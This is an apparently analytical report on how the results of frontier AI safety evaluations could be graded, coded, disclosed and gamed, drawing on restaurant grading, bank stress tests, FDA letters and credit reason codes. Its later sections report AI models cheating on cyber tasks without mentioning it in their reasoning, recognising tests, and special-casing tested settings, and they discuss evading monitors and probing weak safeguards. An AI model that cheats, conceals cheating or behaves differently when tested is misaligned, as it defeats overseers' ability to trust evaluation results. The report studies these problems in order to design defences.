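In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. By mid-January, the county was issuing a grade card after every inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the exact score only if it was below 70. This reverses honours grading by giving detail only about the worst performers. Only a compulsory scheme could do that, since no restaurant would volunteer for it. Some of the county's cities required restaurants to display the card, while others made display optional.

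Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, tracked 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced, and allowed for two changes in the scoring rules. Where restaurants had to display the cards, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent for A restaurants and 0.7 per cent for B restaurants, and fell by about 1 per cent for C restaurants.

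Where display was optional, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 per cent, and the gains for lower grades were not distinguishable from that. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. If so, unravelling failed because customers didn't know the restaurant was hiding a result.

Part of the rise in scores did not reflect better hygiene. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of A grades grew from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003. With so many restaurants receiving an A, the grade was of little use for choosing between them.

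The best-known finding about restaurant grading was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent after it was introduced. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over grading and found that officials or commentators cited this finding in 61 per cent of them. The researchers reproduced the original result but concluded that grading had not caused the fall.

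Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The expanded data showed that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mostly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had struck southern California before the cards existed. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998, they fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles but by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. The researchers then applied the original statistical method to southern counties that had not changed their grading. It estimated a fall of about 24 per cent from compulsory grading that had never happened, close to the 27 per cent it gave for Los Angeles on the same data. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the method, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

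In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, arguing that admissions had fallen clearly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones. The outbreak seems the better explanation, since the decline began several years before the cards. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so those findings stand.

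The Los Angeles evidence compares grades with no published result, so it cannot show whether a coarse grade works better than a detailed one. An experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco comes closer to testing this. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that adding hygiene scores to restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent for restaurants below a threshold score, relative to the others. Adding a warning to the pages of restaurants below that threshold then cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. Anyone who had read the score and knew the threshold could already have worked out the warning, so the extra effect probably came from its prominence. This is good evidence for putting a plain verdict at the top of a detailed record, but not for removing the record.

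AI buyers will probably also respond to a simple, visible result. But a single grade works best when customers want the same thing, as they do with clean kitchens. Leslie cautioned, in a report from the business school where he worked (Stanford GSB, 2005), that a standard rating of health insurers would mean different things to someone who wanted low costs and someone who wanted the best care. A hospital and a software company likewise have different reasons to worry about an AI model.

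It would be much harder to find out whether AI grades reduce harm than whether restaurant grades do. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 food-related hospital admissions a year, and researchers still disagreed about whether grading had reduced them. Ho and colleagues began their re-analysis after finding that such admissions varied too much for a planned trial in Seattle to detect even a 20 per cent effect reliably. A catastrophe that a frontier model helps to cause might happen once in decades or never, so a grading scheme could be ineffective without anyone noticing until one happened. A developer can also replace a model within months, whereas a kitchen stays much the same between inspections.

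### Bank stress tests

Coarse results have a different justification in banking, where information about a bank can cause it to fail. Suppose ten banks depend on investors who keep their money in a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 100. Seven banks have assets worth 110 and three have assets worth 60. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors expect an average of 95 and leave all ten. If it publishes exact values, only the seven strong banks survive. But if it passes the seven strong banks and one weak one, without saying which is weak, investors expect those eight to be worth about 104 on average, and all eight survive. Kamenica, in a review of research on how much information to reveal, notes that partial information about banks' solvency might make everyone better off, even if everyone is fully rational.

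This reasoning does not apply to dangerous capabilities. A weak bank may survive if investors believe it is sound, but a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when the public believes it can't.

In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could withstand a deeper recession, and published projected losses for each. Ten of them had to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve later made the exercise annual, and could object to a bank's plans for paying dividends and buying back shares. It could object on *quantitative* grounds if the bank's capital would fall below a required minimum in the hypothetical recession, or on *qualitative* grounds if the bank had planned poorly, for example by using weak methods to estimate its own losses. In 2014, it objected to five of 30 plans. Four of those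 objections, including the one to Citigroup's plan, were qualitative.

The Federal Reserve objected to the capital plans of both Zions and Citigroup in 2014, but for different reasons. Zions lacked capital, while Citigroup had enough on paper but could not show that its forecasts were reliable. A verdict of "objection" alone would have hidden this difference. An AI developer could similarly fail because its model exceeds a limit or because its test is too poor to support a verdict.

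In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to stop using the qualitative objection for most of these banks. It continued to examine their planning through ordinary supervision, which is largely confidential, so the public lost a verdict based on judgement. In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced the quantitative objection with a stress capital buffer, which is extra capital that depends on each bank's own result. Roughly, the buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imagined recession plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. A bank whose ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent and whose dividends equal 0.5 per cent has to hold a buffer of 3.5 per cent. A bank that just misses a limit therefore no longer faces a very different consequence from one that just meets it.

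Some features of these bank tests suit frontier AI well. They cover few institutions, participation is compulsory, and regulators apply common scenarios. Graduated consequences would also suit it, so that a developer whose model came close to a limit could owe stronger safeguards or more frequent tests than one whose model was far below it. But regulators can express most of a bank's losses in dollars and require capital to cover them. There is no common unit for adding up a model's biological and cyber risks, and no reserve of money would undo a pandemic. Models also change faster than loans, so an annual test that is adequate for a bank could miss several of an AI developer's releases.

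### Drug rejection letters

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies. For many years the agency kept these letters confidential, so the public usually had only the company's version. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

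When the FDA declines to approve a drug, its letter to the company is confidential, but the agency's own researchers could compare these letters with the companies' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) covered all 61 initial letters that the FDA's drug centre had issued for applications between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers broke the letters and press releases into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

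| What the letters contained | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| 61 rejections | No press release for 11, and no matching statement for another 13 |
| 687 statements | 93 matched (14%) |
| 191 statements about efficacy | 30 matched (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 matched (15%) |
| 32 requests for a new clinical trial | 19 matched (59%) |
| 7 reports of higher mortality among treated patients | 1 mentioned |

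For 24 of the 61 rejections, the company announced none of the FDA's reasons. Those reasons were rarely trivial, as 87 per cent of the rejection letters cited a deficiency in safety, efficacy or both.

Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a food and drug law blog, pointed out that several of the researchers worked for the FDA. They described the study as part of an agency campaign to release the letters. Counting statements is also a crude measure, since a request for a minor correction counts as much as a warning about deaths. But the most worrying figures, those on mortality, do not have that weakness.

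A later study found that companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review their applications at all. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 such refusals in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Companies had announced 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons.

Lurie saw three ways to make the reasons public, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*. Companies could release the letters or write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, which he thought would probably require a change in its regulations. The FDA published a first batch in July 2025, but only for drugs it had since approved. In September, it announced that it would release new letters in real time and posted another 89, according to a press release cited by Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter on drug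 safety.

Like these drug companies, frontier developers know far more than the public about why their products fell short, and they usually decide how much to explain, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The drug studies give good reason to expect that such voluntary explanations will leave out the worst findings. The tester should therefore produce a standard record, or at least confirm that the developer's list of reasons is complete.

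Europe's policy also shows that publishing reasons need not deter companies from applying when they cannot sell a product without approval. But AI models differ from drugs in three ways. A developer may keep using a rejected model internally, whereas a rejected drug stays off the market until the company solves the problem. The developer can also retrain the model within weeks, while a drug's formula stays the same after a rejection letter. Finally, trials can reveal higher mortality before a drug goes on sale, but no one can run a trial that counts the catastrophes a model causes.

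### Reason codes for credit refusals

US lenders have sent people coded reasons for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A bare fail, such as saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score, isn't enough. But the official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

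Many lenders use software that adds up points for things like income, debts and time in a job. It is hard to decide which factors caused a refusal, because a few more points on almost any of them might have reversed it. The commentary accepts several methods, including choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can give different answers for the same person.

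| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 24 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant is 15 points short on debts and 10 points short on time in job, so the main reason is debts. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 8 points short on debts and 14 points short on time in job, so the main reason is time in job. Both reason codes are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would not know that it depended on the choice of comparison group. A safety record that ranks a model's failures therefore needs to state its ranking rule.

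The short, fixed vocabulary of lenders' reason codes is the main feature that carries over to AI evaluations. Lenders can produce codes automatically for millions of decisions and still give most people a few reasons they can understand. That volume also lets lenders and regulators check the codes statistically, for example by testing whether applicants with the same points receive the same reasons. A handful of frontier models a year is too few for such checks, and models change quickly enough that last year's cases may be a poor guide.

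Lenders also give their reasons privately to the applicant, who can then repay some debts or dispute an error in the file. A developer would benefit from its own codes in the same way, but it doesn't need them published for that. Other readers need the codes to judge the developer, and some of them might use a named weakness to attack the model. A wrongly refused loan is serious for the applicant, but an appeal or another lender can often put it right. If a model wrongly passes and someone uses it to cause a disaster, correcting the code afterwards won't undo the harm.

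## Which form of result is easier to game?

A developer that learns why its model failed can fix the weakness, or it can change only the behaviour that the test measures. A bare pass-fail verdict makes it harder to tune a model to the test, because the developer learns less from the result. But it also hides nearly every other form of gaming. The second effect is probably larger at present, because developers run most dangerous-capability tests themselves and already know everything that a reason code would reveal.

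### Gaming by developers and by models

| Method | Who does it | With a bare verdict | With coded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to a hidden test | Developer | Slow, because each result reveals little | Faster, because each code points to a weakness |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | Developer | Hidden | Visible if the record names the evaluator and the method |
| Stopping just under a limit | Developer | Hidden | Visible from the score |
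| Submitting a special version | Developer | Hidden | Detectable if the record identifies the version and someone compares it with the product |
| Cheating on tasks | Model | Hidden | Visible if testers notice it and report it |
| Behaving differently in a test | Model | Hidden | Partly visible, if the model shows signs of awareness |

In a dangerous-capability test, a developer games the result by lowering the score, for example by training the model to fail the tested tasks while keeping the skill elsewhere. In a safeguard test, the developer might block only the attacks that the testers use. A model that cheats on capability tasks usually raises its score instead, so it looks more capable than it is and may be judged to fail a requirement that it actually meets. Testers can reverse that effect by counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR did when it corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4.

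### How feedback wears out a hidden test

Outside testers often keep their tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, but each result still reveals some information about the tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how an entrant in a machine-learning competition could exploit this without any skill. The entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score slightly above 50 per cent by luck (about half of them), and combines these by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined list scores well on the hidden questions but no better than chance on new ones.

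The number of different answers the developer could have received limits how misleading a score can be. This follows from a theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015).

1. Suppose a developer submits one model to a test of n randomly chosen items, with no earlier feedback. The probability that the score differs from the model's true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
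2. If each of N earlier submissions returned one of k answers, there are at most k^N possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads the developer to one final model, so that model is one of at most k^N candidates.
3. The probability that any candidate's score is off by more than ε is at most k^N × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk that the tester accepts, gives

ε = √((N ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

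The table applies this to a test with 1,000 items, 20 earlier submissions and δ = 0.05.

| What each earlier submission returned | Possible answers (k) | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.04 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 0.09 |
| One of 32 codes | 32 | 0.19 |
| The exact number of items solved | 1,001 | 0.27 |

In the worst case, safeguards that block 80 per cent of attacks could score 89 per cent after 20 pass-fail results and 99 per cent after 20 coded ones. One of 32 codes carries as much information as five yes-or-no answers, so four coded results can inflate the score as much as 20 pass-fail results. Exact scores reveal even more than codes do, which is a drawback of publishing them.

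These limits describe the worst case, in which a developer extracts everything it can from every answer. Most developers would extract far less. The limits also assume that the items are an independent random sample of the tasks that matter, that the score is an average of item scores between 0 and 1, and that the developer knows nothing about the items except what the answers reveal. If someone leaks the tasks, the limits no longer hold.

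The pass-fail figure is too pessimistic for a developer that stops at its first pass. Every earlier answer must have been "fail", so the developer could have planned all 21 submissions in advance. The term N ln k then shrinks to ln 21, and the limit for the whole series is about 0.06. Dwork and colleagues base one of their methods on the same observation, that predictable answers reveal little about the hidden data.

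All of this matters only when someone other than the developer holds the tasks. A developer that wrote the test has seen every item, so it learns nothing from its own codes. If it publishes them, its rivals can still learn about a shared test. If five developers each submit four versions and every record is public, each of them can learn from all 20. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example of much heavier use, in which the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in machine reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. For those numbers, the formula's limit is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

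Both groups of researchers designed tests that leak less information about the hidden set. Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives an entrant a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. In their simulation, the random-answer attack strongly inflated scores under the usual competition rules but only slightly under the Ladder. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a model's average score on an open practice set with its average on the hidden set. The developer gets back only the practice score if the two are close, or the hidden score with random noise added if they differ. After a fixed number of these noisy scores, the tester stops giving any answers.

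### Evidence from leaderboards

Ordinary competitions have shown less tuning to the hidden data than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little sign of it in 1,785 submissions to a real contest. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than 100 contests with similar findings, but they doubt that this carries over to tests that publish several results per model. Few submissions set a record on a single total score, but many more can be the best under some weighting of ten scores, and each of these reveals something about the hidden items.

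Allouah and Duchi tested this by attacking four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of "routers", programs that send each question to one of two models at random, and combined the successful ones by majority vote. In one condition, they saw a router's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, they saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every task and better on one. The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5 per cent of trials with total scores and 95.2 per cent with task scores.

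This is the closest evidence on reason codes, and it supports the worry about them. But the attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and no safety institute would test that many versions of a frontier model. The danger is greater for an automated service, because software can vary a filter or a prompt thousands of times. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

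A developer that has the test questions can game the result faster. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

### Clearing a limit narrowly

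A pass mark gives no reason to do better than pass, so results can cluster just within the passing range. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2018) found that manufacturers bunch their products at the efficiency level required for the Energy Star label and charge more for certified products. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (2018), Houde warns that a coarse label can crowd out high quality where competition is weak, as it arguably is among the handful of frontier developers.

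Those refrigerators really met the standard, but bunching can also come from false measurements, as it probably did when an unusual number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90. A pass-fail verdict hides both kinds of bunching. Scores would reveal it, but there are so few frontier models that it would take years to distinguish bunching from chance, unless a regulator pooled results across requirements and versions.

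Near a limit, one small decision can change the verdict. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 dangerous tasks. Under Egret's decision rule, the acceptance limit depends on the score and is 14.1 per cent here, so the model fails. The testers then recheck the solved tasks, decide that one was broken and drop it. The score is now 14 of 99, or 14.1 per cent, the limit rises to 14.2 per cent, and the model passes. The task may really have been broken, but testers who look for faults only among the solved tasks will mostly find faults that help the developer. A result recorded only as "met" would leave all this out, while a coded record would at least show that the score was just inside the limit and that one task was excluded.

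### Choosing the evaluator and the version

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the particulate limit, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The auditors had supplied numbers as well as verdicts, so getting more detail from a compromised evaluator does not protect against false results.

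Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants also cut their emissions. An AI standards body could assign evaluators in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder, since few organisations can run these tests, but a second team could repeat a sample of tasks.

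A developer can improve its chance of a pass by commissioning several tests and publishing only the best result, even if every evaluator is honest, because their errors differ. If a model is exactly at the tolerance limit and each independent test has a 5 per cent chance of passing it, the chance of at least one pass is 23 per cent with five tests and 75 per cent with 27.

The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site let some developers test many variants and withdraw scores they did not like. It also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site, but they disclosed this and tested the benefit of multiple submissions themselves.

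Variants of one model resemble one another, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky high score than testing 27 unrelated models would. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 cases on another leaderboard in which one model led the next. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be good evidence even if the developer had submitted only one model. One of the other three leads would no longer be good evidence if the developer had picked the best of three or more variants. A safety record should therefore state how many versions the developer tested and how many evaluators it used. A pass-fail result could easily include both numbers.

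### Products that recognise their test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road. Two Volkswagens that had passed the official laboratory test emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software to detect the official test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

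A reason-coded result from the laboratory would have been as misleading as the pass, because the instruments worked, the readings were within the limit, and the testers had no failure to code. The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the same property under conditions that the software did not recognise.

AI can produce software similar to Volkswagen's without anyone asking for it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three frontier models repeatedly rewrote small programs for graphics chips, and the experiment kept each version that ran faster on a few test settings. Of the 53 programs that beat the original on those settings, 16 did not beat it on an untested one. An audit attributed nine of the 16 failures to programs that treated the tested settings differently. One program ran almost three times as fast as the original at the tested sizes, but at less than a quarter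 of the original's speed at another size. Gallego used one type of chip and mostly one run per task and model, so the 30 per cent failure rate is uncertain, but the code leaves little doubt about how the programs beat the original on the tested settings and failed on another.

Three task descriptions in that experiment accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and some models wrote special code for it. Their programs then passed the hidden test too. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the experiment, the models no longer wrote that code. Reason-coded results carry the same risk if they describe test conditions that the testers mean to use again.

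A language model can recognise a test from its wording. Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 found that the model was aware of being tested but did not underperform, and a simple pass would have hidden that awareness. But a reason code for awareness can also be gamed. If developers trained models to stop mentioning that they were in a test, the code would disappear from the records even though the models were still aware.

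### Cheating in UK AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, UK AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat. The institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that breaks the rules or is outside the task's scope. The models had to find hidden text in a simulated computer system, and nobody had prompted them to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates, each based on 475 runs.

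| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between the two Claude models, though probably not the gap between the top and bottom of the table. UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that training methods matter more.

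A language model monitored the reasoning and actions in each run. UK AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, although any remaining false alarms would raise the rates. The figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

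When UK AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A reason code for cheating that relied on either source would miss many cases. The code should therefore come with the detection method and its known error rate. Otherwise, a poorly monitored model with no recorded cheating could look better than one that UK AISI had examined closely.

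### Defences

Fresh items are the most direct defence against tuning. If testers replace the whole set, the number of earlier submissions resets to zero, and the limit in the 1,000-item example falls back to 0.04. Competitions on the website Kaggle do something similar, using one part of the hidden data to score entries during the contest and another to decide the final ranking. A standards body could let developers practise on one set and receive detailed codes, then base the official verdict on a single run on another set. It would have to pay for two sets of difficult tasks and keep their difficulty similar, or verdicts from different quarters would not be comparable.

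New test items also have to be hard to guess. In Gallego's experiment, models prepared for settings on short public lists even without a disclosure. Tests with unusual sizes and different kinds of data exposed programs that had specialised. Gray Swan takes new attacks from its public contests, which should make them less predictable than attacks from one team.

Limits on resubmission make it harder to pass through tuning or luck. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting how many private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three, and not letting developers withdraw scores. A cap has to cover subsidiaries and partners too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, even with the Ladder, the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. But a strict cap could stop a developer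 from retesting after a real repair. It seems better to allow the retest, use fresh items and publish the number of attempts.

Testers can also make the codes coarser. Grouping 32 codes into four reduces the limit after 20 submissions from 0.19 to about 0.13. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a hidden test that gives only yes-or-no answers. Delaying the codes is more attractive because it preserves their detail. If testers publish the verdict immediately but withhold the codes until they retire the items, the codes reveal nothing further about any item still in use. The codes may still reveal what kind of task comes next, and after a delay of several months, the model may no longer be on the market.

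Fixing the rules in advance prevents the broken-task manoeuvre. Before testing, the evaluator would register the limit, the number of runs, the grounds for excluding a task and a promise to check solved and unsolved tasks equally. Preregistration doesn't help if the developer has already tuned the model, and the wording of a rule can be gamed. One of Gallego's tasks banned programs from containing the test settings as constants. The winning program obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose by reading the setting while it ran and then choosing its fast code for the tested value.

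Catching a cheat like Volkswagen's requires checks on the product in use, which none of these measures provide. Evaluators can buy access through ordinary customer accounts, repeat part of a safeguard test and compare the results with the official record. Gray Swan already tests new releases and publishes every result, so a developer cannot submit a special version or withdraw a bad score. However, customer accounts do not allow tests with the safeguards off, so a check on dangerous capabilities requires access inside the company. A test is also harder to disguise from a model than from a car, because the model reads the task. Evaluators can make tasks resemble real use more closely, but they cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack to see whether it would.

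## What can be made public, and what should only auditors and regulators see?

An evaluator who tests a model inside the company, with the safeguards off, learns things an attacker would like to know. Some of these should stay confidential, but a developer can use confidentiality as an excuse to hide a result that is merely embarrassing. Most fields of a coded record are harmless, so it is usually possible to withhold the dangerous ones and publish the rest.

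### How a result can help an attacker

A safeguard code can show attackers which protection is weak, and a capability code can show them which dangerous skill a model has. The capability code may help novices most, because they can't tell good laboratory advice from bad and could learn from an expert's tests which model to trust. A score just inside a limit suggests that a better harness or a bigger token budget might take the model past it.

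The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, also warns of attention hazards. A report with no useful instructions may still make someone aware that AI could help with a biological attack. This effect is hard to measure, and one more result probably adds little to it because so many people now discuss the danger openly.

Publishing a bare fail also helps attackers. If five models have eight protections each, one of the 40 protections is weak, and an attacker needs a week to probe each one, a blind search takes 20.5 weeks on average. A bare fail identifies the model and cuts the average to 4.5 weeks, saving 16. A reason code that identifies the protection cuts the search to one week, saving another 3.5. With only one model on the market, the code would account for the whole saving. But real attackers don't know that a weakness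 exists, so even then they would learn from a fail that the search is worth starting.

Withholding the fail doesn't solve this, because if a standards body normally publishes a pass on the day of release, a missing pass looks like a fail. Testing before release is safer, because attackers can't yet use a model that fails. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short gave attackers very little, since the company wasn't going to release the model.

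The hazard of publishing a result also depends on what attackers could find out for themselves. FAR.AI estimated that someone with its tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so calling that model weak saved an attacker almost nothing. Publishing a working attack would be much more serious for a model with an estimated jailbreak cost of more than $14,000.

### Sorting the fields

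The Forum's brief sorts information from biology evaluations into three tiers. The public can see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also see full threat models and detailed methods. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets go only to those who need them to manage the risk. Similar reasoning can apply to a coded record.

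| Field | What an attacker could learn | Normal audience |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement, decision rule, evaluator, date, number of attempts | Almost nothing | Public |
| Validity codes, such as broken tasks | Little | Public |
| Verdict | Which model to try | Public |
| Exact score | How capable the model is, and how close to the limit | Public for a clear pass, otherwise in bands |
| Protection that failed | Where to concentrate | Developer and regulator until a fix or a deadline |
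| Full elicitation method and harness | How to get more out of the model | Trusted experts |
| Working attacks, dangerous task content, transcripts | How to cause the harm | Developer, evaluator and relevant agencies |

The Forum marks eight of its 18 kinds of information as ones whose disclosure depends on the result. Some experts argued that a developer claiming that its model *lacks* a dangerous skill should publish more than usual. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and if it is true, the details reveal little sensitive information. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only an overall risk level.

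Withholding more detail after a fail makes sense as protection against attackers, but fails would then come with the fewest public reasons. Readers could also guess that the most heavily redacted fails were the worst. If evaluators withheld the same fixed list of fields after every fail, the amount of redaction would not show which fails were worse.

Many of the experts also wanted elicitation methods published, while others feared that the methods would help people misuse models. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent or general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. This works fairly well for a reason-coded result, because a reader who knows the token budget, the number of attempts and the hours spent can recognise a weak test without being able to copy the harness.

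Fields that are harmless on their own can become hazardous in combination. For example, one evaluator might report that a model has reached a biology threshold, and another that a particular filter on the same model often fails. An attacker who reads both learns that the model is worth attacking and where to start. Whoever decides what to release therefore has to check what others have already published about the model.

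### Ways to release part of a record

Coarser codes hide the exact weakness. In the example with eight protections, a code that narrowed the weakness to four of them would leave the attacker 2.5 weeks of work instead of one. Scores can also be reported in bands, but one band must end at the highest passing score. Egret's rule passes a model that solves 14 of 100 tasks and fails one that solves 15, so a program could confirm a pass from the band "10 to 14" but not from "10 to 15".

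**Delay** postpones the hazard of publication without removing detail from the results. The Forum's brief suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The time limit removes an incentive to neglect repairs, since a developer could otherwise avoid publishing a weakness by never fixing it.

A redaction with a stated reason shows readers that something is missing and why. "Withheld: public safety" and "withheld: trade secret" should be separate codes, because the second protects only the developer. A developer would prefer to use the first, so an independent body should confirm when it applies, much as STREAM recommends.

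**A cryptographic fingerprint** lets a developer prove later that it has not altered a confidential record. The simplest fingerprint is a hash, but a plain hash protects a short record badly. If the only unknown is how many of 100 tasks a model solved, anyone can hash all 101 possible records in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The developer therefore puts a long random string s in front of the record r and publishes

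c = H(s ‖ r)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings. If s has 256 random bits, an outsider would have to search about 2²⁵⁶ strings, which is impossible in practice. When the developer later releases s and r, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the record is the original one. If each field has its own fingerprint and random string, the developer can reveal one field now and another next year.

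The evaluator should file a single fingerprint for each test in a public register, because a developer could otherwise fingerprint two versions of the data and later reveal only the better one. A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could show that a count satisfies the decision rule without revealing the count. Readers would then know that the verdict follows from the recorded data, but not whether the data are correct.

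**Full reports for regulators** include the transcripts, attacks and tasks, so someone outside the company can look for errors that no public record would expose. But storing every developer's worst failures in one place would attract spies. It may be safer for inspectors to read the most dangerous material at the company, on monitored computers.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software security has faced this conflict for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, allows time for a fix and then publishes. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, gives suppliers 90 days. If they meet that deadline, it withholds the technical details until 30 days after the fix.

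In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week. It names the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. A safety evaluator could similarly publish a fail immediately, along with the date when it will publish the reasons. Customers would know to be careful, and the developer would have a public deadline.

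AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that affect how long an evaluator should wait before publishing a jailbreak. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for every user within hours, so a short wait may be enough, but a company that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies. A fix for one jailbreak may also leave close variants working. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so an evaluator may have to warn all of them before publishing.

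A dangerous skill is a harder case. A developer can block requests that use it, but the skill stays in the model, and anyone who gets past the block can use it. Waiting for a fix before publishing the finding therefore makes little sense. A better rule might be to publish the general finding at once and keep the dangerous content confidential indefinitely.

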